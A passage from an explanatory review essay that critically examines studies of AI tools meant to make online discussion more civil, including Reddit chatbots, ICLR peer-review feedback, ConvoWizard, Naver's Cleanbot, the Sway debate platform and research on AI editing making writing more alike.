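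People may still have meant what they said, even if it made no difference. When a participant told the chatbot that he had been disturbed by another user and had "said something I shouldn't have", the quarrel was already over. The next quarrel would have a different provocation, and the chatbot would not be there. Twitter's prompt was far less thoughtful, but it appeared while the person could still delete the insult. Some of the remorse may also have been for show, since the invitation came through the channel moderators use to contact members.

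Everyone in the control groups had had a comment removed by moderation, and in the first wave everyone had also received a message saying that an algorithm had flagged the comment as toxic. The removal and the message may have had some effect of their own, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to them.

### Objections to correction by a bot

Participants often found the chatbots condescending, particularly when the bots told stories or cited community norms. A few didn't want software telling them what to do, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Foote and colleagues point out that stories and appeals to norms can work between people but seem to put people on the defensive when they come from a bot. One man might accept a story about a hurtful comment if it came from the person who had received the comment, but a chatbot has no such experience.

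Others objected to the norm itself. One participant accused the chatbot of enforcing "namby-pamby speech patterns" and of controlling people's thoughts by controlling their speech. Another refused to accept responsibility for the whole site's atmosphere. Several said that moderators used the rules to push an agenda. A more tactful chatbot would not have resolved these complaints, because they were about who gets to make the rules.

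Participants also argued that the chatbot lacked the context to see why a comment was not toxic. It received only the comment, not the thread. Foote and colleagues published a random sample of ten comments that qualified people for the study, and most are plainly abusive. But one calls politicians stupid and says that only merit should earn people opportunities, which is close to the library complaint in tone and purpose. Another is a one-line joke about having taught "mine" to leave at the sound of a swear word. The joke insults nobody, but Perspective API gave it a score of 0.91, so someone invited to discuss its toxicity had reason to feel misunderstood.

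### More specific reviews at ICLR

The peer-review experiment at ICLR 2025 was an easier test. It measured whether people would revise the text they had just received advice about, whereas the Reddit experiment tested for changes over the next month. Reviewers also have a professional duty to be useful, and the advice came with some authority. In an example from the study by Chen and colleagues, an email from an associate programme chair thanked the reviewer and offered suggestions to make the review "more actionable". Reviewers knew that a language model had written the suggestions.

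The agent that checked reviews for vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments consisted of five calls to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted feedback separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth checked the merged version for accuracy and removed trivial points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Four automated reliability tests then checked that the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review, and had the right format. If the feedback failed twice, the reviewer received no feedback, which happened with 829 reviews.

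None of the four tests checked whether the advice was correct. Correctness depended on the fourth call and on an instruction to mention a misunderstanding only when certain and to quote the relevant passage. As a result, the agent rarely pointed out misunderstandings, though these may be the errors authors most want caught.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. Using another language model, Thakkar and colleagues counted about 12,200 suggestions that these reviewers adopted, out of the agent's roughly 69,800 in total. Reviewers who revised added 80 words on average, but they were often the better organised ones, who had submitted early and might have written more anyway. The randomised comparison, which includes everyone selected for feedback, shows a gain of 14 words per review.

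To assess the quality of the revisions, Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar write that feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases". That claim is too broad, because the team chose the 100 reviews from those whose authors had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them.

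Length may also have influenced the ratings. The revised reviews were usually longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who evaluate peer reviews are easily swayed by length. Comparing these reviews with ones that reviewers in the control group revised unprompted would have helped, since a second look can improve a review without any advice.

The published examples show how review comments became more specific. One reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method only on classifying images. The agent proposed two questions about how the method might work for other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the comment easier to answer, but the new ideas came from the agent, which its developers had not designed to contribute any. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models.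 When the agent pointed out that the paper already gave results for one Llama model, the reviewer replaced the mistaken question with a new request to the authors about a newer version and a particular dataset.

Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been in the feedback group, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. This is some evidence that authors found the reviews more useful and that the discussion was better, but authors may simply have had more questions to deal with. Reviewers can also get a language model to do the extra writing, a practice that became much more visible at ICLR 2026. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference was not significant.

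The trial by Thakkar and colleagues provides little support for the claim that AI feedback makes peer reviews more polite. That claim appears in the headline of George Mason University's *This AI can improve your peer review* (2026), a notice directing readers to coverage in Nature, which adds "and make it more polite." When the researchers sorted the feedback by subject, all five groups concerned clearer or more specific criticism, and nearly half of the suggestions asked reviewers to clarify concerns about methods. Advice about unprofessional remarks was too uncommon to form its own group. The main results include no measure of tone before and after feedback.

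A review can become more specific without becoming kinder. "The experiments are weak" might become a list of seven missing experiments, which would help the authors but also upset them. Before the trial, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2024) promised in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* to run an anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and the people who oversee them. Authors' answers would be a better guide to whether they felt respected than the length of their replies to reviewers.

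### Warnings of rising tension

ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView, comes closer to everyday argument. Its forecasting model learned from conversations in which moderators had removed uncivil comments. When a user pressed "reply" in a conversation with a risk score above 0.55, the extension showed a warning on a red background, which was deeper for higher risk. It then rescored the conversation every five seconds as the user typed. A second box turned red if the draft raised the risk, or green if it lowered the risk in a tense conversation. The extension described the conversation as tense but didn't suggest wording or tell people what to post.

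Chang and colleagues tested the extension in two phases. In the first, volunteers used it for a month and then filled in a survey, with no control group, and 47 people finished. Most liked it, and 54% thought it had stopped them from getting into a fight. But people who volunteer for a civility tool are likely to approve of one, and nobody can check whether a fight would have happened without it.

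The second phase lasted two months and randomised posts rather than people. Each time a participant joined a discussion under a new post, the warnings were randomly turned on or off for that discussion. Only 14 people finished. This design compares how the same person writes with and without warnings, which is useful in such a small group. It cannot measure lasting change, because people who learned from the warnings would also write differently in discussions without them, and the difference between the two would shrink. The analysis also departed slightly from the random assignment. The researchers matched replies by author and level of risk, discarded those without a match, and occasionally used a reply from the first phase.

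In tense conversations, people spent an average of 190 seconds on a reply with the warnings and 174 seconds without them. As they wrote, the estimated risk tended to fall slightly with the warnings and rise slightly without them. Chang and colleagues call these effects small and treat them as leads for further research.

The falling risk scores need careful interpretation because participants could, in effect, see them while writing. One said, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." This might mean finding a kinder way to disagree, or trying synonyms until the colour changed. As in the trial of humility feedback, the same model produced the warnings and measured their success. The extra drafting time does not depend on the model's judgement, so it is better evidence that people paused, though it does not show what they were thinking about.

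About 62% of survey participants said false alarms were a common reason for disagreeing with the extension, and nearly half wanted more transparency. One complained of having to rethink a whole statement without learning why a change had helped.

### Ranking civil posts higher

A platform can also leave writers alone and change what readers see. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ways of doing this with 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. A browser extension rearranged their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two of the five methods used Perspective API to score posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One moved high-scoring posts up, and the other also moved insults and moral outrage down.

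The main question was how participants felt about supporters of the two parties. Moving civil posts up reduced hostility between parties by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant, according to the Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*. The version that also moved hostile posts down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, which was significant but still very small. Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting hostile posts may matter, but they cannot be certain because they could not distinguish the two versions statistically.

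These results are hard to compare with Twitter's 6% reduction in offensive replies, because they measure readers' feelings rather than how people wrote. Unlike coaching, ranking doesn't interrupt anybody, and it can reach people who would dismiss every prompt. But the experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so the people who wrote the posts had no reason to notice. If a platform ranked everyone's posts this way, Stray and colleagues expect that politicians, journalists and others who depend on attention might adapt. They would then learn a discourse norm from the size of their audience, without a prompt stating it.

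## Records of tools in everyday use

Most platforms switch a tool on for everyone at once, which leaves no control group, so researchers compare what people wrote before and after. These records can cover millions of ordinary comments, but it is hard to tell whether the tool or something else that changed in the meantime caused any difference.

### Comments on Korean news

Kernell and Noh (2026), in *The AI Referee*, studied more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source. Naver had introduced two automated interventions to flag incivility. They trained two deep learning models to categorise comments as those interventions would, so that they could apply the same standard to comments from before and after. The share of uncivil comments fell significantly after each intervention. The numbers of comments and commenters fell after the first but rose after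 the second, so flagging incivility doesn't necessarily discourage people from commenting.

The interventions were probably two versions of Cleanbot, Naver's AI comment filter. Buaeri reports in *Naver's AI for Blocking Malicious Comments Knows* that Naver applied Cleanbot to all news comments in November 2019. At that stage, it hid comments containing profanity. Lee reports in *Naver Uses AI to Analyze Sentence Context and Prevent Malicious Comments* that Naver upgraded it in June 2020 to judge whole sentences, so that it could also hide insults without swear words. For instance, the Korean word for rubbish is fine in a comment about litter but an insult when used for a person.

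Cleanbot is more a filter than a coach. It hides a comment from readers without suggesting anything better, so writers have to work out for themselves what was wrong. Because the researchers' models imitate the filter, they probably miss what it misses. If people learned to disguise their swear words, as some did on Twitter, the record could show an improvement that readers would not notice.

Much else was happening at the time. Two celebrities, Sulli and Goo Hara, died by suicide in late 2019, and many Koreans blamed online abuse. According to *Closing Pandora's Box on Naver*, Naver's response in 2020 included removing comments from entertainment news and making each user's comment history public. Naver also suspended comments on sports news in August 2020, according to The Korea Times' *Web portals suspend sports news comment services to stop hateful remarks* (2020). The Naver data that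 Kernell and Noh describe on their project page, *Understanding the Causes and Consequences of Online Hate Speech*, run to October 2020, so they span these changes, the start of the pandemic and a parliamentary election.

Closing comments on one section can lower a site's overall share of uncivil comments without changing anyone's behaviour. If celebrity news attracts a fifth of all comments, and 20% of those are uncivil compared with 10% elsewhere, then 12% of all comments are uncivil. Closing comments on celebrity news would lower that figure to 10%. Whether this affected the Naver results depends on which sections the 39 million comments came from.

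Kernell and Noh can rule out some other explanations because they followed individual users. Incivility fell among people who had been rude and people who had not, and among frequent and occasional commenters. The overall drop therefore can't be due only to rude people leaving, a serious possibility on a site where a small minority writes a large share of the comments. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) examines this inequality in 260 million Naver comments. The drop also can't be due only to regression to the mean. People who were unusually rude in one period tend to be less rude in the next, because their rudeness was partly chance. Regression to the mean would also have made unusually polite people ruder, but they didn't become ruder.

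Individual records cannot rule out a cause that affected everybody. People might have become more careful because the two deaths shocked them, or because they knew that anyone could now look up their old comments. Comparing Naver with a portal that had no new filter would be useful, but its rivals Kakao and Nate suspended sports comments at the same time.

The participation figures are also hard to interpret, because the number of comments depends on how many articles accept them. Rajadesingan found in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that The New York Times opened comments on more articles when it adopted AI-assisted moderation. The increase was largest in soft news and smaller on contentious social issues, and the quality of the comments hardly changed overall.

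From 23 April 2026, Naver closes the comment section of any article on which Cleanbot detects too many malicious comments, including articles about politics and elections, according to Asia Economy's *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments* (2026). Someone with a polite objection to a government policy can lose the chance to post it because of what other people wrote.

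### Reddit after ChatGPT

A message doesn't show whether its writer asked a general chatbot to soften it. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for indirect signs of such use in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They conclude that after the release of ChatGPT, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative, while hostility and toxicity declined. They attribute the growing divide to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the text they are responding to. Since people often reply to political allies, AI-assisted replies would mostly reinforce views that both people already share.

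The study covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. Wang and colleagues compared the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, then subtracted the corresponding change from a year earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes seasonal patterns. They attributed the remaining change to ChatGPT, assuming the two winters would otherwise have been alike.

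To measure political slant, the researchers looked for phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" makes a comment's score more liberal and "gas prices" makes it more conservative, even if the writer blames oil companies for the prices. The scores agree very poorly with those of seven other classifiers of political language. The strongest correlation is about 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

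The table shows how each group's average slant changed from before 30 November to after it, calculated from the paper's regression results. Negative numbers mean a move in the liberal direction.

| Group | 2021–22, before ChatGPT | 2022–23, ChatGPT released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group moved much in the year ChatGPT was released, and they did not move apart. Nearly all of the estimated polarisation comes from the previous year, when both groups moved towards the centre.

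Regression to the mean can explain that earlier movement. Wang and colleagues classed people as liberal or conservative by the average slant of their comments from June to November 2021, which includes the comparison year's autumn "before" period. Some people counted as liberal only because they happened to use Democratic phrases that autumn, and they used fewer over the winter. The ChatGPT year shows no such drift because all its comments were written long after November 2021. Subtracting one year's drift from the other's stability then produces an apparent divide.

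The paper's checks support this reading. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates six months and a year too early, when there should have been no effect. The two groups appeared to converge, by amounts similar to the divergence in the main result. The researchers argue that this rules out an existing trend towards polarisation. But a false date also moves the sorting months to a different part of the comparison, where regression to the mean would produce convergence. The main effect is also about four times larger among less active users. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people relied more on ChatGPT, but an average based on a handful of comments also varies more by chance.

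The finding on civility doesn't have this problem, because the researchers did not sort people by how rude they were. But toxicity scores fell by only about 0.002, or roughly 1% of the average, and the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Wang and colleagues describe the fall as equivalent to moving a typical comment into the least toxic fifth. This sounds impressive only because at least half of all comments already score close to zero, so a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

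The statistical evidence that hostility fell is much stronger. The hostility score measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", and words such as "racist" and "intolerance" are close to it. A comment condemning racism could therefore score as hostile, and a change of subject could lower the forum's average.

The subject probably did change. The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, so the weeks before ChatGPT's release included the end of a national campaign, while the comparison year had no midterms. A forum might well calm down after an election, and the checks with false dates tested only political slant, not civility. Hostility also fell more among very active users, who showed fewer signs of using ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues infer that polite AI text changed the forum's norms and that people adapted, but the same pattern would appear if something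 unrelated to ChatGPT had calmed everyone down.

Their main evidence for a change in norms is that even comments they classed as human-written became more civil. To identify those comments, they used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They counted the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, whatever the true share was. One comment in the paper credits ChatGPT and has a human score of 0.13. Since a quarter of all comments scored below 0.01 and half scored below 0.17, the score cut-off for the lowest 30% was probably below 0.13, which would put this comment in the human group. The findings also held when they counted 10% or 50% of comments as AI-assisted. This supports the findings if the detector works, but they would probably also hold if it could barely tell the two kinds of text apart.

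Better detection would not fully solve the problem. If few people used ChatGPT for Reddit comments in its first three months, most of the "human" comments were human, but it's hard to see how so little AI text could have changed how polite people were across such a large forum. If many people used it, the "human" group probably contains a lot of AI text, which is more polite. The comparison of human comments also lacks the control year, so it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the campaign's end.

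### How Sway guides a conversation

Sway, a chat platform that coaches students who disagree, keeps records of its use. The philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella developed it at Carnegie Mellon University, and universities still use it. Professors quoted in The College Fix's *Debate tool brings controversy into the classroom* (2026) credit it with more productive discussions of subjects such as immigration and abortion.

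Cullen and DiBella describe an AI-based teaching tool called Sway in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*. An instructor chooses the topics, students record their opinions, and Sway tries to pair each student with someone who disagrees. If it has to pair two who agree, it picks one at random to play devil's advocate. An AI called Guide takes part in every chat, asking difficult questions, pointing out hidden assumptions, supplying facts and calming things down. When a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a rephrasing meant to keep the core of the message. Students cannot paste text into the chat, which the developers say has almost eliminated cheating with AI. Afterwards, a quiz tests how well each student understood the other's arguments.

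A student may reject a suggested rephrasing, but unlike on Nextdoor, doing so brings a moderator, Guide, into the conversation. Some students will accept the new wording just to avoid that, so acceptance is weak evidence that they think the rephrasing is better or says what they meant. Cullen and DiBella say the rule keeps the conversation from being derailed, and a human moderator would probably step in at the same point. But a human moderator could also decide that the original wording was fair, whereas on Sway the system that suggested the rephrasing also supplies the moderator. Students cannot override Sway's block on slurs and personal attacks.

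The Sway platform rarely suggests that students rephrase a message. *Sway*, a leaflet from Heterodox Academy, gives figures for more than 11,000 students; the organisation promotes open inquiry in universities and helped develop the platform. The platform flagged fewer than 0.4% of over 250,000 messages as unconstructive, which is fewer than 1,000 messages. At least nine in ten students therefore never saw a suggested rephrasing, so rephrasing is unlikely to explain much of any general change in their opinions. The experimental tool for intellectual humility, by contrast, flagged at least one comment from nearly everyone. Sway's low rate may mean that students are polite when they talk to a classmate for a course, or that the platform has a high threshold for flagging messages.

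### Why opinions can seem to moderate

The leaflet's main claim is that 56% of students who started at either end of the opinion scale ended the conversation with a more moderate view. On subjects such as abortion, immigration and gender, the figure was 51.5%. The figures come from more than 10,000 pairs of answers, given before and after a conversation, and Heterodox Academy mentions no control group.

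The lack of one matters because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Imagine 150 students who rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7 and whose opinions never change. On any given day, of the 50 who strongly agree, 40 answer 7 and 10 answer 6, and of the 100 who agree a little less strongly, 20 answer 7, 60 answer 6 and 20 answer 5. In the first survey, 60 students therefore choose 7.

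A week later, the students answer again without having discussed anything. Of the 40 strong believers who chose 7, eight now choose 6. Of the 20 others who chose 7, 16 now choose a lower number. So 24 of the 60 students who first chose 7, or 40%, seem to have moderated. They had no room to move up, so any change looks like moderation. Meanwhile, 24 other students have moved up to 7, so the number choosing 7 is still 60.

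This example shows that Sway's 56% is hard to interpret without knowing how many students would have moved anyway. It does not show that chance explains the figure, since nobody knows how much real students' answers vary. The leaflet also claims that students are almost five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one. That claim has the same weakness, because students at either end of the scale can move in only one direction.

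Another figure in the leaflet, a 23% fall in the share of students with extreme views, is better evidence of a real shift, because in the example that share did not fall at all. If this means that the share became 23% smaller, then for every 100 students who began at an extreme, 56 left but about 33 others arrived, offsetting more than half of the departures.

Even the net fall could be partly due to chance, because Sway pairs students who disagree. A student who happens to choose 7 one day is easier to match with an opponent than one who chooses 4, so the pairs may include too many people whose first answer was more extreme than usual. Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that opinions move about 1.5 points closer together on a 7-point scale, but pairs chosen for being far apart would tend to move somewhat closer by chance. Students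 may also give a milder answer because they can tell what the exercise is for.

A randomised test could settle much of this. Some students could answer twice before their chat, which would show how much their answers vary without one. Others could talk to a classmate without Guide. If their answers moderated as much as those of students who used Guide, the conversation itself would explain the change, and a university could get the same result by pairing students to talk.

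### Whether moderation is success

An opinion at the end of a scale can be reasonable. Someone who strongly agrees that the 2020 US presidential election was legitimate is right, and would be less right if they moved to "somewhat agree". Sway's early studies included discussions of that election. In *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions*, a report for The Verge, Field (2025) asks when moderation between two opinions is bad and who decides.

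DiBella told Field that close to half of students say they changed their mind about something, but acknowledged that this alone does not measure success, because they might have moved towards a falsehood. He also said that students become less confident in their views, and that the team wants opinions to be "more malleable". Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident.

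Some of Sway's supporters reject changing minds as a goal. Dan Stone, an economist who used Sway in his classes at Bowdoin College, said the purpose was respect and understanding, Jones reported in *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*. The quiz on a partner's arguments fits that purpose much better than the share of students who moderated their views. A student could finish a conversation just as opposed to abortion as before but able to explain the case for it far more accurately. Yet Heterodox Academy's leaflet leads with the moderation figures, and a university persuaded by them may come to treat agreement as the goal.

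The developers have also tested whether Guide favours one side. More than 600 politically diverse Americans evaluated real transcripts and perceived no directional bias, but they did notice bias when the researchers introduced it. The second result makes the first more convincing because it shows that the raters could detect bias. In a separate survey of over 3,500 students, 87% agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect and 3% disagreed.

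These tests measure whether Guide seems fair to both sides, which is not always the same as being accurate. If one student says the 2020 election was stolen and the other says it wasn't, a balanced moderator would give the false claim too much credit. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a similar objection in the comments on Cullen and DiBella's article. He thought a human should choose the topics because some claims, such as that a group of people is subhuman, do not deserve a search for mutual understanding. Cullen replied that instructors already do. This gives each instructor a good deal of power over what counts as open to debate.

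### Replacing human facilitators

Sway grew out of Cullen's course Dangerous Ideas in Science and Society, which used 15 teaching staff to help run discussions. One commenter on the article, identified only as Nick, accused the developers of celebrating that they had made those staff redundant. He argued that people should teach other people how to disagree, and that practicing in a text chat avoids everything that makes disagreeing in person hard.

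Cullen answered that most instructors do not have the option of using 15 assistants instead of Sway. Wages for his own assistants and graders had come to around $40,000, which his department could afford only with help from a generous dean, and hundreds of students were still on the waiting list. He said the alternative for most large classes is no regular guided discussion. He also said Sway's moderation often exceeded what he could provide himself. Another commenter, Tomas, argued more modestly that AI is better than nothing, even if philosophers are better than AI.

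Cullen's budget argument is convincing, but it is strongest where there are no discussion leaders to replace. A university that employs them could use the same low cost as a reason to cut them. Sway's figures don't compare Guide with a trained person, so they can't show what students would lose.

They also do not show whether the skills carry over to conversations in person. Cullen and DiBella expect the skills to carry over and planned to test this. At the University of California, Los Angeles, students who used Sway six times in a sociology course told their instructor, Abigail Saguy, that they got better at disagreeing. But Saguy had combined the chats with in-person interviews and reflection exercises, which may have helped at least as much.

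### Columbia and Sway's funding

The dispute became more political when Field reported in September 2025 that people at Teachers College, part of Columbia University, were testing Sway for possible use in teaching conflict resolution. Columbia had expelled pro-Palestinian protesters, agreed to a $200 million settlement with the Trump administration that restored its access to federal funding, and promised to work with organisations on constructive dialogue. After publication, a spokesperson said Sway was one of many options the university was exploring and she knew of no decision to adopt it.

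An anonymous source at Columbia told Field that the university kept organising conversations "evacuated of politics and history and context". Joseph Howley, a classicist there, objected to treating disagreement and dissent as "problems to be solved rather than fundamental values to be cherished". Cullen agreed that campus disagreements were not problems to be smoothed over, and said Sway was designed to help students practise disagreeing, "not to manufacture agreement".

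Both sides may be right, because the critics were mainly objecting to Columbia's motives and Cullen was defending the tool's design. Sway pairs students with each other, but a student who opposes the university's investments or its treatment of protesters has a dispute with the administration. A chat with a classmate cannot resolve that dispute, however fair the moderator is. If a university offers such chats instead of an answer, it responds to a complaint about its own conduct by teaching students how to talk.

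Field also reported that the US intelligence community pays for DiBella's postdoctoral position. Sway's other funding has come from several foundations, the Omidyar Network and Carnegie Mellon. DiBella said the intelligence programme funds basic, unclassified research and gets no special access to data, because everything the team shares is public and excludes transcripts. Heterodox Academy adds that conversations are encrypted and that students can choose whether to take part in research. These are meaningful protections, and nothing in Field's report suggests that the funders influenced Guide. Even so, a Columbia student thinking of criticising US support for Israel might reasonably have wanted to know who funded Sway before using it.

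## Tests of whether AI editing makes writing more alike

Sway's rephrasings can make a student's message slightly calmer, but if a million people accept rephrasings from the same model, their messages may also start to resemble one another. This loss of variety across many people's writing is called homogenisation. Nobody can detect it by reading one person's text. It matters for coaching tools because they could make a forum more civil while also making everyone in it sound the same.

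### How researchers measure likeness

Researchers usually begin by using a program called an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about and how it is written. Similar texts get similar numbers. The researchers then score how similar each text is to every other text in its group and average the scores. If the average is higher among people who used AI than among people who didn't, the AI group's writing is more alike.

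Three invented comments about the library illustrate the calculation. One resident calls the councillors idiots, another says Gran used to get her large-print westerns on Saturdays, and a third quotes visitor numbers from the council's own report. A crude embedding model rates each comment from 0 to 2 for anger, personal detail, figures and stock phrases, in that order. An AI editor then makes all three open with "I was disappointed to learn" and tones down the rest.

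| Comment | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Idiots | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| Gran's westerns | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| Visitor numbers | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |

The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Every vector in the table has a length of √5, so the divisor is always 5. Any two comments overlap only in their stock phrases, so the average similarity over the three pairs is (1 × 1) / 5 = 0.2 before editing and (2 × 2) / 5 = 0.8 after.

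Each comment may still have improved. A councillor rating them one at a time might give every original 5 out of 10 and every revision 7, because the revisions are clear and insult nobody. But a councillor who reads all three revisions learns less about who uses the library and why than one who reads the originals. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) similarly points out that studies that score only the quality of essays cannot detect this kind of loss.

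Experiments with fiction have had similar results. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on why AI-assisted texts look alike, describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 people wrote short stories, some with access to up to five AI ideas. Readers rated the stories by writers with this access 8.1% more novel than those written without AI, but the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another. Lee also reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies found a small but statistically significant homogenising effect.

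### A trial in which people chose how much AI to use

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an argumentative essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot and told the other 45 to write without AI. Many of those with access hardly used it, so the researchers divided the 55 into light users, who ignored the chatbot or only asked it for information and advice, and heavy users, who relied on it to write. The published statistics imply 26 heavy users and 29 light users.

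Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays also used about half as many pronouns, which suggests less writing from personal experience. On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the essays' vectors, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster of their own, while the essays written without AI were widely scattered. This looks like homogenisation, but t-SNE can shrink or stretch clusters, so the average similarity over all pairs of essays would be firmer evidence.

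The most discussed result is a rise of nearly 70% in the share of essays that GPT-4o judged neutral on the question. Judging from the group sizes and the published test statistic, 18 of the 45 essays written without AI (40%) and 18 of the 26 by heavy users (69%) appear to have been neutral. These counts would make the rise 73%, but the paper gives 68.9%, which no whole numbers of essays can produce in groups of this size. Either way, heavy users wrote only about eight more neutral essays than they would have at the rate of the group without AI. The gap of 29 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 52 points.

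A larger problem is that access to the chatbot was randomly assigned, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them. If so, they would have written neutral essays anyway, and that neutrality would be wrongly attributed to the AI. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people into light and heavy users before analysing the results, which prevents them from choosing a dividing line to suit the results but does not make the two groups alike.

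Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, about 54% of everyone with access wrote one, compared with 40% of those without. A gap of that size could plausibly be chance in a study of 100 people.

Light users rated their essays much as the control group did, and their essays were spread over the same part of the map. This is some evidence that heavy users were not simply different people to begin with. If undecided writers had all chosen heavy use, the remaining light users should have differed from the control group in the opposite direction from the heavy users. The check is weak because there were only 29 light users, but it makes it more likely that heavy use caused at least part of the difference.

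Neutrality is sometimes appropriate. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether money leads to happiness, and 40% of people gave some version of it without help. But neutrality would weaken a resident's argument for opening the library on Saturdays.

### The same drafts, revised by people and by models

To avoid self-selection, Abdulhai and colleagues also took 86 essays about self-driving cars that people had drafted and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT. They had three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revise the first drafts, then compared the results with the writers' own revisions.

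The models changed the essays much more than the human writers did, and mostly in the same direction, while the writers' small changes went in different directions. On a measure of how much word choice changed from the draft, where 0 means no change, human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which altered the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.48. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while human writers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. In some cases, a model removed a writer's doubts about self-driving cars altogether.

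Texts can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike. If an editor made all 86 essays more formal by the same amount, the differences between them would remain. To converge on a single style, the essays would have to move in different directions, because they started in different places. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that models impose a common change, but weaker evidence that variety fell.

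Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that meaning shifted even when they asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections. But for the "minimal" edits, they told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which most people would not call minimal. The grammar instruction was stricter, and the shifts it produced were between a fifth and a ninth as large, depending on the model.

When the model was told to correct only grammar, the shifts in meaning were about three times larger if it also received an expert's comments on the draft. Those comments explained how to revise the essay, so the larger shifts may have come from the model following them. Without the comments, the grammar edits preserved most of the original meaning, but not all of it.

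Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety more directly. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science papers from before ChatGPT, had three older models polish them, and calculated how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text. When the models received an instruction about syntax and grammar, this variance fell by 18% to 25% in five of six comparisons. It rose by 23% in the sixth, Llama 3's edits to the computer-science papers, but that rise was not statistically significant. Even light editing seems to reduce stylistic variety in most cases.

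The two studies disagree about whether AI editing preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models kept the core content, because 87% of the edited texts had a similarity to the original above 0.95. But a text can score high even after an important change. Deleting the one sentence in an essay that warns about accidents leaves most of its words and subject matter in place, so the score may barely change.

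### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Peer reviewers at ICLR 2025 received AI advice on reviews they had written. For ICLR 2026, a detector made by the company Pangram classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review the detector classed as entirely human-written and one it classed as entirely AI-generated. They then had a language model list up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

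About 14% of human reviews listed lack of clarity as one of a paper's main weaknesses, compared with 6% of AI reviews. Human reviews were also more likely to praise clarity (17% versus 12%). Only 7% of AI reviews mentioned scalability as a weakness, but that was about twice the share of human reviews. Language models can easily extract the meaning of a badly written paper, which may be why their reviews seldom criticize clarity.

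The average score was 4.43 in AI reviews and 4.13 in human reviews on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 0.3 points, or about 7%. The project's web page gives the difference as 10%, and the paper's abstract gives it as a full point, which the averages do not support.

Each pair of reviews concerns the same paper, so the quality of the papers can't explain these differences. The reviewers were different people, though, and those who handed the review to AI may have been busier or less critical. The comparison also covers only the average review of each kind, so AI reviews could have different priorities from human ones and still vary as much among themselves. Authors expect independent opinions from their reviewers, and they get fewer if two reviewers use the same model.

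### Indian and American writers

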